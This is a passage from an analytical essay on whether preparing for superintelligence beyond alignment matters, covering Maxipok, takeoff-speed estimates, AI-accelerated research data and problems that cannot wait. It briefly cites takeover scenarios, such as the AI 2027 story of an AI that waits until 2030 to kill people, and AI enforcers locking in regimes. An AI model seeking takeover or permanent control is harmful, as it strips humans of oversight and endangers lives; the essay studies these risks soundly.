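A defender could reply that the differences would average out with enough groups, but that wouldn't show that survival is all we can influence. If 10,000 territories each had an independent 30% chance of being used well, the share used well would almost always be between 28% and 32%. The value of the future would then cluster either near zero, if nobody survived to settle them, or near 30% of the maximum. But early laws or values could affect all the territories at once. If they raised each territory's chance to 35%, the upper cluster would move to around 35% of the maximum, contrary to Dichotomy.

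### Uncertainty about the theories

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that we don't know which of these theories is true. If you give equal credence to Dichotomy and to a theory that puts 60% of the probability on middling futures, you should put about 30% on middling futures overall, which is far more than Dichotomy allows.

They admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures are much better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories should count for more in our decisions. For example, you might give 10% credence to a theory on which the best future is worth 1,000, and 90% to one on which it is worth 1. The first theory would contribute 100 to your expected value and the second 0.9, so you should act almost as if the first were true.

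They find no good reason to think that the stakes are higher if societies converge or if value has a ceiling. For Extremity of the Best, it depends on how we compare value across moral theories. If we assume that all theories agree on how bad some ordinary event is, such as stubbing your toe, then the best futures are enormously better if Extremity of the Best is true than if it is false. If we assume instead that the gap between the best and worst possible futures is the same on every theory, the best futures are not enormously better.

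The stubbed-toe method has a serious problem because ever more extreme theories come to dominate it. If the best uses are 10 times better than typical ones on one theory and 1,000 times better on another, the method gives the second theory a hundred times as much weight. A theory on which they are 100,000 times better gets a hundred times more again, and it seems unreasonable to offset this by being a hundred times less confident in that theory. The same reasoning applies at ten billion times and beyond. MacAskill and Assadi think this shows that the method gives too much weight to theories with extreme upsides. But they don't have an agreed alternative, so uncertainty is weaker evidence against Dichotomy than the division of resources is.

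### Survival and quality in one formula

If Dichotomy is false, we need to consider how good the future will be as well as whether there will be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for this. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we act. With catastrophe worth 0, the benefit of acting is

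(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the benefit from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second is the benefit from changing the quality of the futures that avoid it. Maxipok uses only the first, which is reasonable if Dichotomy keeps the second close to zero.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the difference with a world in which small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that would kill everyone. Governments can prevent this by forming a strong world government. Doing so would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would permanently entrench more authoritarian rule and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. If we set *K*₀ to 1, the benefit is

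(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Choosing the world government therefore loses 4% of what a safe and free future would be worth, yet following Maxipok means choosing it. If the risk of extinction had been above 5%, the world government would have been the better choice.

The result also depends on the danger lasting only one century. If a 1% risk returned every century and only a world government could remove it, humanity without one would have about a 6% chance of not surviving six centuries, which is worse than a 5% loss of value. The example shows that reducing existential risk can be a mistake, but not that it often is.

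Improving the quality of the future could also do more good than improving the chance of survival. For one optimistic scenario, *Convergence and Compromise* supposes an 80% chance of survival and an average value of 10% of the maximum if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, while raising the average value by one point would add 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, eight times as much. But nobody knows whether raising the average value by a point is also eight times harder. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill considers this uncertainty the strongest argument against his approach.

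### If everything has to go right

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-best future may depend on getting many questions right, such as how to treat digital minds, how to divide up outer space and whether a larger population is better than a smaller, happier one. They suggest that the value of the future could be a product of many factors, so that failing badly on one would lose most of it. With five factors at 50% each, the future would achieve about 3% of its potential, and with a hundred, less than one part in 10³⁰.

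*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* infers that, if there are hundreds of factors, improving the quality of the future could be astronomically more important than surviving. Carl Shulman concludes nearly the opposite in a comment on the article by MacAskill and Moorhouse. He argues that if so many things can go wrong, fixing one would still leave the future almost worthless. He thinks much more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get all the factors right together, and that we should mainly try to prevent disasters that would disrupt that process.

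Shulman's argument is probably a better defence of Dichotomy than the three that MacAskill and Assadi consider, because it explains both clusters. Futures in which people get each factor right or wrong independently of the others end up near worthless, and those in which something makes them get every factor right end up near the best. MacAskill replies that the argument depends on the number of factors. If there are only about five, society might get four right without our help, and we could make a large difference by working on the fifth.

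But Shulman's argument supports preparing for more than misaligned AI. His example of a disaster to avoid is a permanent dictatorship with foolish or malicious aims, and he says the dictator could be an AI or a human.

### A weaker Dichotomy

Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose too easy a target. In Effective Altruism Forum comments that appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a few cases in which it gives the wrong answer don't refute it. He thinks we should ask how often it works compared with other rules, and says that MacAskill and Assadi don't show that their alternatives would do better.

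He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. In this form, most things that could become permanent and predictably make the future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. He allows exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

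The weaker claim makes the world government look like an unusual case. A permanent authoritarian government would probably destroy much more than 5% of the future's value, and if it destroyed over 90%, following Maxipok would mean opposing it. The rule also has a practical advantage, since rival governments can agree to avoid extinction more easily than they can agree on what an ideal society is. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* correctly objects that people don't know how to reduce existential risk, because they can't tell whether to slow AI down or press on. But knowing how to improve the next million years of civilisation is at least as hard.

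Cotton-Barratt's version is a reasonable defence of Maxipok, but it gives little support to the dilemma argument. If most bad permanent changes count as existential catastrophes, then limits on who may control powerful AI, protections for digital minds and rules for settling space could all help to prevent one. Someone who accepts the weaker Dichotomy therefore has reason to work on all of these, even if a superintelligence would do exactly what its owners asked.

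### The very long run and people alive today

The debate about Dichotomy is about the total value of a future that might last for millions or billions of years. On that scale, a single century, however terrible or wonderful, matters little compared with how things go afterwards. If civilisation lasts a million centuries and all are equally valuable, ruining one loses a millionth of the total.

A "near worthless" future is therefore one with a tiny fraction of the best possible value, and it could still be good by ordinary standards. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of such a future as barren or hollow. Even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The lower cluster could include both a world in which everyone alive today has a long and happy life and one in which they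 all die next year.

This makes it hard to defend the whole dilemma using Dichotomy, because premise 3 is implausible once the bad outcome includes people who are alive and well. Someone who mainly cares about people alive now needs other reasons to decide what to prepare for. The years before and just after superintelligence arrives could contain a large part of what matters to them.

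## Fifth check: how long does the transition last?

The transition runs from AI that can replace human researchers to superintelligence and whatever settlement follows. If it lasts 15 years, a child who starts school at the beginning will be an adult by the end, and good schools and hospitals will have helped her along the way, even if a catastrophe comes later. If it lasts two weeks, there will be little time for such benefits. The dilemma argument considers only the final outcome and leaves out what happens to people during the transition.

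### What counts as slow

Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

Much of the later debate starts from a definition in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, a fairly normal rate today, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. In a fast one, growth would jump from something like today's rate to 100% a year with little in between.

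Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, because people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they make the thing itself. A slightly worse superintelligence would already bring very rapid growth and great military power, so the world would be very different from ours by the time superintelligence arrived.

However, world output may be a poor guide to danger, because an AI system or its owners could gain decisive power while the economy was still growing at an ordinary rate. Some researchers therefore measure takeoff by what AI can do. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate 100%. The AI Futures Project measures from the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's human programmers, to superintelligence,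 an AI that beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they beat the median professional. The same takeoff could last two years by one of these measures and ten by another.

### What sets the speed

According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025), AI can speed up its own development by improving AI software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Software can improve fastest, because nobody has to build a factory first.

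How far software improvements can go on their own depends on the returns to research. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but AI systems may become better at finding them. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what it calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of the research speed-up from AI takes less time than the last.

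The length of the transition is very sensitive to the ratio between each doubling time and the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take a little over three years. With a ratio of 1.2, they take 26 years. The AI Futures Project used a ratio of about 0.7 for *AI 2027*. Eight months later, the median in its new model was 1.2, counting only improvements in taste, although doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. More computing power and better coding would make the takeoff quicker than these ratios suggest.

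Experiments also need computing power. A laboratory with a million brilliant researchers and one computer would have a long queue for the computer. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a standard economic formula for this problem. Let *s* measure how badly extra research labour makes up for a shortage of computing power. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most

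2^(1/*s*).

With *s* = 0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or about 30 times today's pace. With *s* = 0.5 it is only 4 times, and with *s* = 0.1 it is about 1,000 times. Forethought quotes Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. Very capable researchers might design experiments so well that they need fewer of them, or their best ideas might still need large, slow tests.

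Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds a reason to expect such a bottleneck. Much of the measured progress in software may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs, and researchers may struggle to find more of these using small experiments. But Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

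Physical production takes longer than AI self-improvement. In *AI 2027*, AI improves itself to superintelligence in 2027, and over the next two years robots build factories that make more robots. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the AI waits until 2030 to kill people to be sure it can manage without them. A transition can therefore last for years after superintelligence arrives.

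### The latest estimates

Davidson and Houlden modelled the software route for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The paper gives about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software improvements alone will produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means what better software and more computing power together have recently achieved in a year.

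The paper's inputs include guesses about how efficient AI software could ever become. Davidson and Houlden asked various people for these estimates, then had others review the results. In a reply to critics on LessWrong, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would give more probability to really dramatic explosions.

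The AI Futures Project measures calendar time from an automated coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, its December 2025 model gave a 26% chance that the transition would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at ten or perhaps a bit more.

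The group's August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), lowered the probability of the fastest takeoffs by including the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software. Halstead also thinks automating hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Lifland's probability of a takeoff lasting ten years or more is lower if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as the August forecasts assume, than if governments slow it down.

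These figures are judgements informed by a model. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model very much on arrival dates, and he trusts it even less on takeoff. But the figures are still a problem for fatalists, because on Lifland's estimates there is a 40% chance that the transition will last at least three years, which is long enough for a great deal to happen to people.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

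If AI were about to take off very quickly, we might expect AI research to be accelerating already. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how much the company's coding agents contribute to its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

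These percentages measure how often agents can do a task alone, not how fast research is going, and the length of each task is itself an estimate. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. If half of a project's time were spent waiting for experiments and agents saved 46% of the other half, the project would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

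Google DeepMind has published a more direct measure of the speed of progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

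The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. Still, the index, which showed no acceleration, is better evidence about speed than an executive's remark in an interview.

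Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual programmers vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4 times, up from 1.25 in a survey of heavy users seven months earlier. Staff probably overestimate the effect, but that would explain the rise only if they had also become much more biased. Kokotajlo puts the true figure at about 2 and thinks an automated coder would correspond to a figure of about 20.

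It is also getting harder to tell how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that METR is struggling to keep its measurements up to date with the systems. One reason, which Kokotajlo gave a year earlier, is that METR compares models with people doing the same tasks, and longer tasks cost far more to build and to pay people to attempt. He worried that, by 2027, nobody would be able to tell steady growth from the start of an explosion. Better measurement is therefore a useful preparation in itself, since governments can hardly respond to an acceleration they can't detect.

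### Living through a slow transition

A long transition gives other disasters more time to happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a severe disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, and that good preparation would halve it. The table shows the total risk over transitions of different lengths.

| Length of transition | Total risk at 1% a year | Total risk at 0.5% a year | Percentage points saved |
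|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| Three years | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Fifteen years | 14% | 7% | 7 |

For a disaster that would kill 400 million people, preparation saves about a million lives in expectation if the transition lasts six months, and 27 million if it lasts 15 years. These estimates don't depend on whether the superintelligence turns out well.

We can combine this with Lifland's December estimates by treating the 30% of transitions under a year as lasting six months, the next 30% as lasting two years, and the remaining 40% as lasting ten. Halving the yearly risk then lowers the total risk over the transition by about 2.2 percentage points on average. More than four-fifths of that reduction comes from the ten-year transitions, so someone deciding whether to prepare for ordinary disasters should give a slow transition considerable weight, even if they think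 it is less likely than not.

Saving people from a pandemic is worthwhile even if, as a fatalist might reply, a superintelligence is going to kill everyone a few years later. A doctor wouldn't refuse to treat a patient because she had ten years left to live. Other benefits of the transition count too. If AI cures a painful disease five years before a catastrophe, many people have five years without pain, and if governments share the gains from automation during those years, fewer families spend them in poverty.

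A better objection, from Lifland, is that slow takeoffs feel less pressing "because we can do stuff about them later". This is a good reason to work first on whatever a fast takeoff would leave no time for. It doesn't help the fatalist, because it assumes acting later will work. It also applies only to measures people can put in place quickly once they see the need.

The transition may also last longer than people's chance to change its outcome. In *AI 2027*, most people live comfortably through 2028 and 2029, but Lifland places the point of no return at around the end of 2027. Preparations that improve those two years would still have some value, but any meant to change the outcome would have to take effect before 2028.

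#### Choosing a longer transition

The length of the transition is partly up to us. The AI Futures Project describes the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* as the "least bad plan" it knows of. Rodriguez and Cox, who work on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, summarise Kokotajlo's argument that about a decade of slower, more transparent development would give people time to solve alignment, share the benefits of AI and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

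The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would make a later slowdown possible, not for a slowdown now. The transition may be long if those tools exist when AI research starts to accelerate, but it may be short just because nobody built them. So anyone who says there will be no time to prepare is partly predicting that others won't prepare.

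A delay also leaves more time for an ordinary disaster. At a risk of 1% a year, ten extra years add almost ten percentage points, so a delay is worthwhile only if it improves the final outcome, or life in the meantime, by enough to make up for that.

### A century in ten years

A lot could happen before the outcome even if the transition is fast, so a fast transition may not rescue the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment of a compressed century suggests this. They ask us to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of the hundred years from 1925 had arrived within ten years, while people went on thinking and deciding at their normal speed.

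On that schedule, physicists would have tested an atomic bomb less than eight months after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders 13 days to find a way out, would have lasted 31 hours. The first scientific warning about the ozone layer came in 1974, and governments took until 1987 to agree on a treaty protecting it. If industry had developed ten times as fast during those 13 years while diplomats worked at their usual pace, 130 years' worth of industrial change would have taken place before they signed.

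The thought experiment also shows a weakness in the table, which is based on the assumption that risk builds up with each year. Some risks build up with each invention instead. If every ordinary year's worth of technological progress brings a 0.1% risk of disaster, a century's worth brings about 9.5%, whether that progress takes a hundred years or ten. A fast transition would then carry as much risk as a slow one, with less time to deal with each danger.

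The shorter the transition, the larger the share of a measure's benefit that depends on preparing beforehand. Suppose the measure that halves the yearly risk in the table takes two years to put in place, as a vaccine factory might. In a 15-year transition, it lowers the total risk by about 7 percentage points if it is ready at the start, and by about 6 if people only begin building it then. In a three-year transition, waiting until the start to build it cuts that reduction from 1.5 points to 0.5. In a six-month transition, waiting cuts it from 0.25 points to zero, because the transition ends before the measure is ready.

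### When takeoff is too fast for most preparations

The same figures also support the other side, because the total benefit in the six-month case is only 0.25 points, a small fraction of what the measure achieves over 15 years. If risk builds up with time, such measures can achieve less in a very fast transition, however early people start. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, new vaccine factories, retraining schemes and unemployment insurance would make hardly any difference before the outcome arrived. People who are confident of such a takeoff have good reason to give these measures low priority.

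Even if the transition lasted only a week, people would still have some preparations to make. Lifland imagines that a fast takeoff could include a moment when one actor, or a small group of governments and companies, can decide how the whole future goes. There might be many AI systems later, but what they did would follow from that decision. It would then matter a great deal whether the systems were aligned, whether thieves had been able to steal them, and whose orders they obeyed. People would have to settle all of this before the week began, and some of it, such as who may give the orders, is a matter for law as well as engineering.

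A very fast takeoff therefore gives some support to the alignment-only version of the argument but none to the fatalist one. Even a takeoff of 11 months, which is in the fastest group in Lifland's estimates, is long enough for a pandemic, an election or a war. To dismiss everything except alignment and control, a person would need to expect a takeoff of days or weeks, and the time needed to train each new model makes that harder to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect disaster from the first system people can't correct, don't rely on a fast takeoff.

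## Sixth check: which problems can wait for an aligned superintelligence?

Suppose the transition goes as well as anyone could hope and produces an aligned superintelligence that tries to help everyone. It can solve in an afternoon problems that have occupied universities for decades. Much of what people did beforehand would then hardly matter. This is the strongest case for waiting, and the argument's defenders are right that deferral, or leaving a problem for such a system to solve later, is sometimes the best plan.

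To find out when, we can turn the analysis in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* into four questions to ask about any problem:

1. Does the problem arrive before the help does?
2. Does the chance to deal with it close before then?
3. Does dealing with it take years, however much intelligence is available?
4. Would work now bring the help sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it?

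The problem can wait if all four answers are no, but any yes is a reason to start earlier. Premise 2, which says that preparation is useless if the superintelligence is benevolent, is true only if the answers are all no for every problem.

### Problems that arrive first

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can help people govern the disruption. They estimate that the world spends about ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so there is already plenty of money for such disruption. AI can also correct false beliefs. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But a propagandist can use a persuasive system as soon as it works, while a fact-checking system does little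 good until people trust it, which may take a long record of being right.

New weapons may also come early, and so may attempts to seize power, because neither requires a superintelligence.

A defender of the argument might reply that people only have to hold out until an aligned superintelligence arrives. Whether they can depends on how long they have to wait and whether the damage is reversible. If AI-written propaganda distorts an election six months before the superintelligence arrives, voters can correct the result at the next election. But a superintelligence couldn't bring back people killed by an engineered pandemic.

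### Chances that close early

The main treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged since 1967. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on space by around 2027. If those agreements last as long, they will still apply when AI makes it possible to mine asteroids on a huge scale. Governments are also settling the first norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become.

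AI researchers may have only a few more years of influence over their employers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* still have this influence. Companies need researchers, so a large group of them could refuse to work for any company that crossed certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest forming a "union of concerned computer scientists" to do this, and they warn that most of the researchers' influence will disappear once AI has automated their jobs.

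The rules that companies write for their models' behaviour, known as model specs, may also be hard to change later. Companies usually treat them as provisional. But James Tillman, in a paper summarised on Forethought's *Our research* page, argues that training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations could keep them in place for much more capable systems. If hundreds of millions of people are used to an assistant that agrees with them, a company may lose customers by releasing a franker one. The company could ask a superintelligence whether to change the rules, but a system trained under the old rules might be biased towards keeping them. Tillman therefore wants companies to act now to make later changes easier.

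### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The United States and China could agree that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both countries could gain from this, because a country would value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources more than a 20% chance of getting all of it.

For example, let the value of a share *s* be its square root, √*s*. Owning everything is then worth 1, and each additional slice adds less value than the one before. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning the race, its rival has an 80% chance, and the winner takes everything. Under the agreement, each country gets a share equal to its chance of winning.

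| | Value of racing | Value of the agreed share |
|---|---|---|
| Country with a 20% chance | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Country with an 80% chance | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries do better by agreeing. The underdog would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2, and the favourite would accept any guaranteed share above 64%. That leaves 32% of everything for them to bargain over.

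After the race, the winner has no such reason to agree. It already has everything, which is worth 1, and sharing would reduce this to 0.89, or to 0.45 if the underdog won. Sharing was attractive because each side might have lost, and that risk is gone. The loser has nothing to offer in return. A superintelligence could draft an excellent treaty, but it couldn't give the winner a selfish reason to sign. The superintelligence might share the resources anyway if its makers had built it to serve everyone, but they would have had to decide that earlier.

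An early agreement isn't certain to work either. If each country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will want more than 64%, and no division can satisfy both. A government may also want to spread its ideology over as much of space as possible and value resources in direct proportion to their amount. It would then value a guaranteed 20% exactly as much as a 20% chance of everything.

The hardest problem is trust, because the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, though they think AI could help. But the countries may not need complete trust. With the figures in the table, an underdog that would keep its own promise gains by signing if it thinks its rival is more than about 31% likely to keep its promise too. For the favourite, the threshold is about 47%.

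### Work that takes years

In November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require leading AI companies to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. One sponsor said in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), that they were still seeking advice on the text. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

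If Congress had passed the law on the day the outline appeared, those measures would have started in May 2028, around the time Kokotajlo expects the first automated coder. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will follow within a year. In such a fast transition, a law with an 18-month delay would come too late unless Congress had passed it beforehand.

European law has taken longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The postponement shows that passing a law early doesn't guarantee it will take effect on time.

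The FRONTIER Act, another bill on advanced AI, went from discussion draft to formal introduction in only seven weeks, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. But by early December, more than four months later, it still wasn't law. A superintelligence could write a bill in seconds, but legislators would still have to agree on it, a regulator would have to hire staff, and companies would need time to comply. Governments could shorten all of this in an emergency, though they would have less time to find mistakes.

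Changing who is in charge also takes years. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last for years, and finding a replacement can take months or longer. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken office before anyone knew when it would arrive. How well they use superintelligence may depend on what they have already learned, since people can't learn a new subject much faster because the world is changing faster.

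### Getting better help sooner

Early work can help AI contribute to a particular problem sooner. For example, researchers who collect good data on disease outbreaks may be able to train a useful warning system a few months earlier. During a very fast transition, that could determine whether the system is ready before an engineered disease appears. Speeding up AI in general is much less useful, because it also brings the dangers forward.

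Officials may also be unable to use help that already exists. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements and train staff before AI advice becomes vital. Getting leaders to listen may be harder. They could already choose impartial experts as advisers, but they often choose people they know, or people who are loyal and share their ideology.

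Developers can improve the help a superintelligence gives by deciding what kind of adviser they want. It might help a politician with any selfish plan, or it might refuse and explain what would be better for the country. Some hard cases are easy to foresee. Suppose a company trains a model to obey the US Constitution and also to follow the president's orders. What should the model do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, and how sure must it be before it refuses? A company that leaves such questions to a future superintelligence still has to give it some initial view of whom to obey.

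People can also work now to extend access to superintelligent help beyond a few company executives and officials, while keeping information about bioweapons restricted.

### Could a superintelligence undo our mistakes?

A benevolent superintelligence would probably correct many of our mistakes, such as a badly designed tax, and defenders of deferral can point to this. But an aligned system that respects promises and property might honour a foolish treaty about who owns the asteroids, and a system that overturned every arrangement it disliked would alarm most of us. In other cases, the people who benefit from a mistake may control the system.

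Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices that are hard to reverse. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) favours a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that allows for degrees. They count a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature need not exist yet. For example, if one country's victory in a race would settle what kind of government the world will have in a thousand years, that victory is a lock-in even if the government changes often in the meantime.

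Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions permanent. In MacAskill's summary, rulers who dominated the world could do this in four steps:

1. Train an AI system whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution.
2. Give it the means to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of it in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems now in charge still have the same goals.

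MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. The copies protect the regime against accidents. If ten vaults each had an independent 10% chance of losing their copy in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But copying doesn't protect against a flaw that every copy shares. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor accept this in another Forethought paper, which proposes putting an AI enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system.

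Two countries could also use AI enforcers to make treaties binding, including the agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence. Each would need to verify what the other's systems were trained to do, which nobody can yet do reliably.

#### First claims in space

According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company that took the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent advantage. It could have about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. But in a more detailed Forethought analysis, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate only about a 5% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a decisive strategic advantage, and about an 85% chance that it would give a big lead from which others could recover.

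First claims on other stars might be more durable. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a star system may be easy to defend even against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first groups to arrive could then keep what they took indefinitely. This is speculation about technology that nobody has built, but if it is right, a superintelligence developed after these claims were made might be able to do little about them.

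#### Does anything last?

MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence scepticism" for the view that the effects of everything except extinction fade away over a long enough period. History gives this view some support. Empires have fallen, religions have changed, and nobody can say how a battle four thousand years ago affects us now. MacAskill replies that technology might remove the main causes of change.

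| What has ended past arrangements | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | A cure for ageing, or digital copies of the rulers |
| New generations have different values | The ability to choose the values of AI systems and perhaps of children |
| New inventions upset the balance of power | A point at which few important inventions remain |
| Rivals take over | A single dominant power, or territory that is very easy to defend |

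He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but still ends up in one slot.

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. They might secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and use those to secure it for 40 more. After ten such steps, they would have ruled for more than ten thousand years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But each step can fail. If each had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be about 60%, and it would keep falling towards zero with further steps unless they became safer. The argument therefore depends on whether power gets easier to keep.

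Even people who take lock-in seriously have found the case for it incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists it among his argument's weakest points in *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as expected variance. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and his essay doesn't derive it from a model.

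Still, persistence scepticism is an awkward view for people who want to work only on alignment. If an AI takes over, it will probably build a civilisation of its own. A sceptic who says that nobody can predict whether one surviving civilisation will be better than another therefore has no long-term reason to prevent the takeover, though they may want to save the people it would kill. Even the effects of extinction might partly fade. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation, and that there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space if nobody on Earth did.

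### What can wait

Searching for drug candidates by hand is an example of work that can wait. Suppose a team finds one promising candidate a year, and in five years an AI system will find a thousand a year. The system will match the team's five years of work in less than two days. The team's candidates would still be valuable if they reached patients much sooner than the system's, but testing a drug on people takes years, so few of them would.

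MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics, because drug development relies on slow and expensive experiments. Someone who wants new medicines quickly could therefore leave the search for drugs to AI and work on making clinical trials faster, which will be needed even more when there are thousands of candidates to test.

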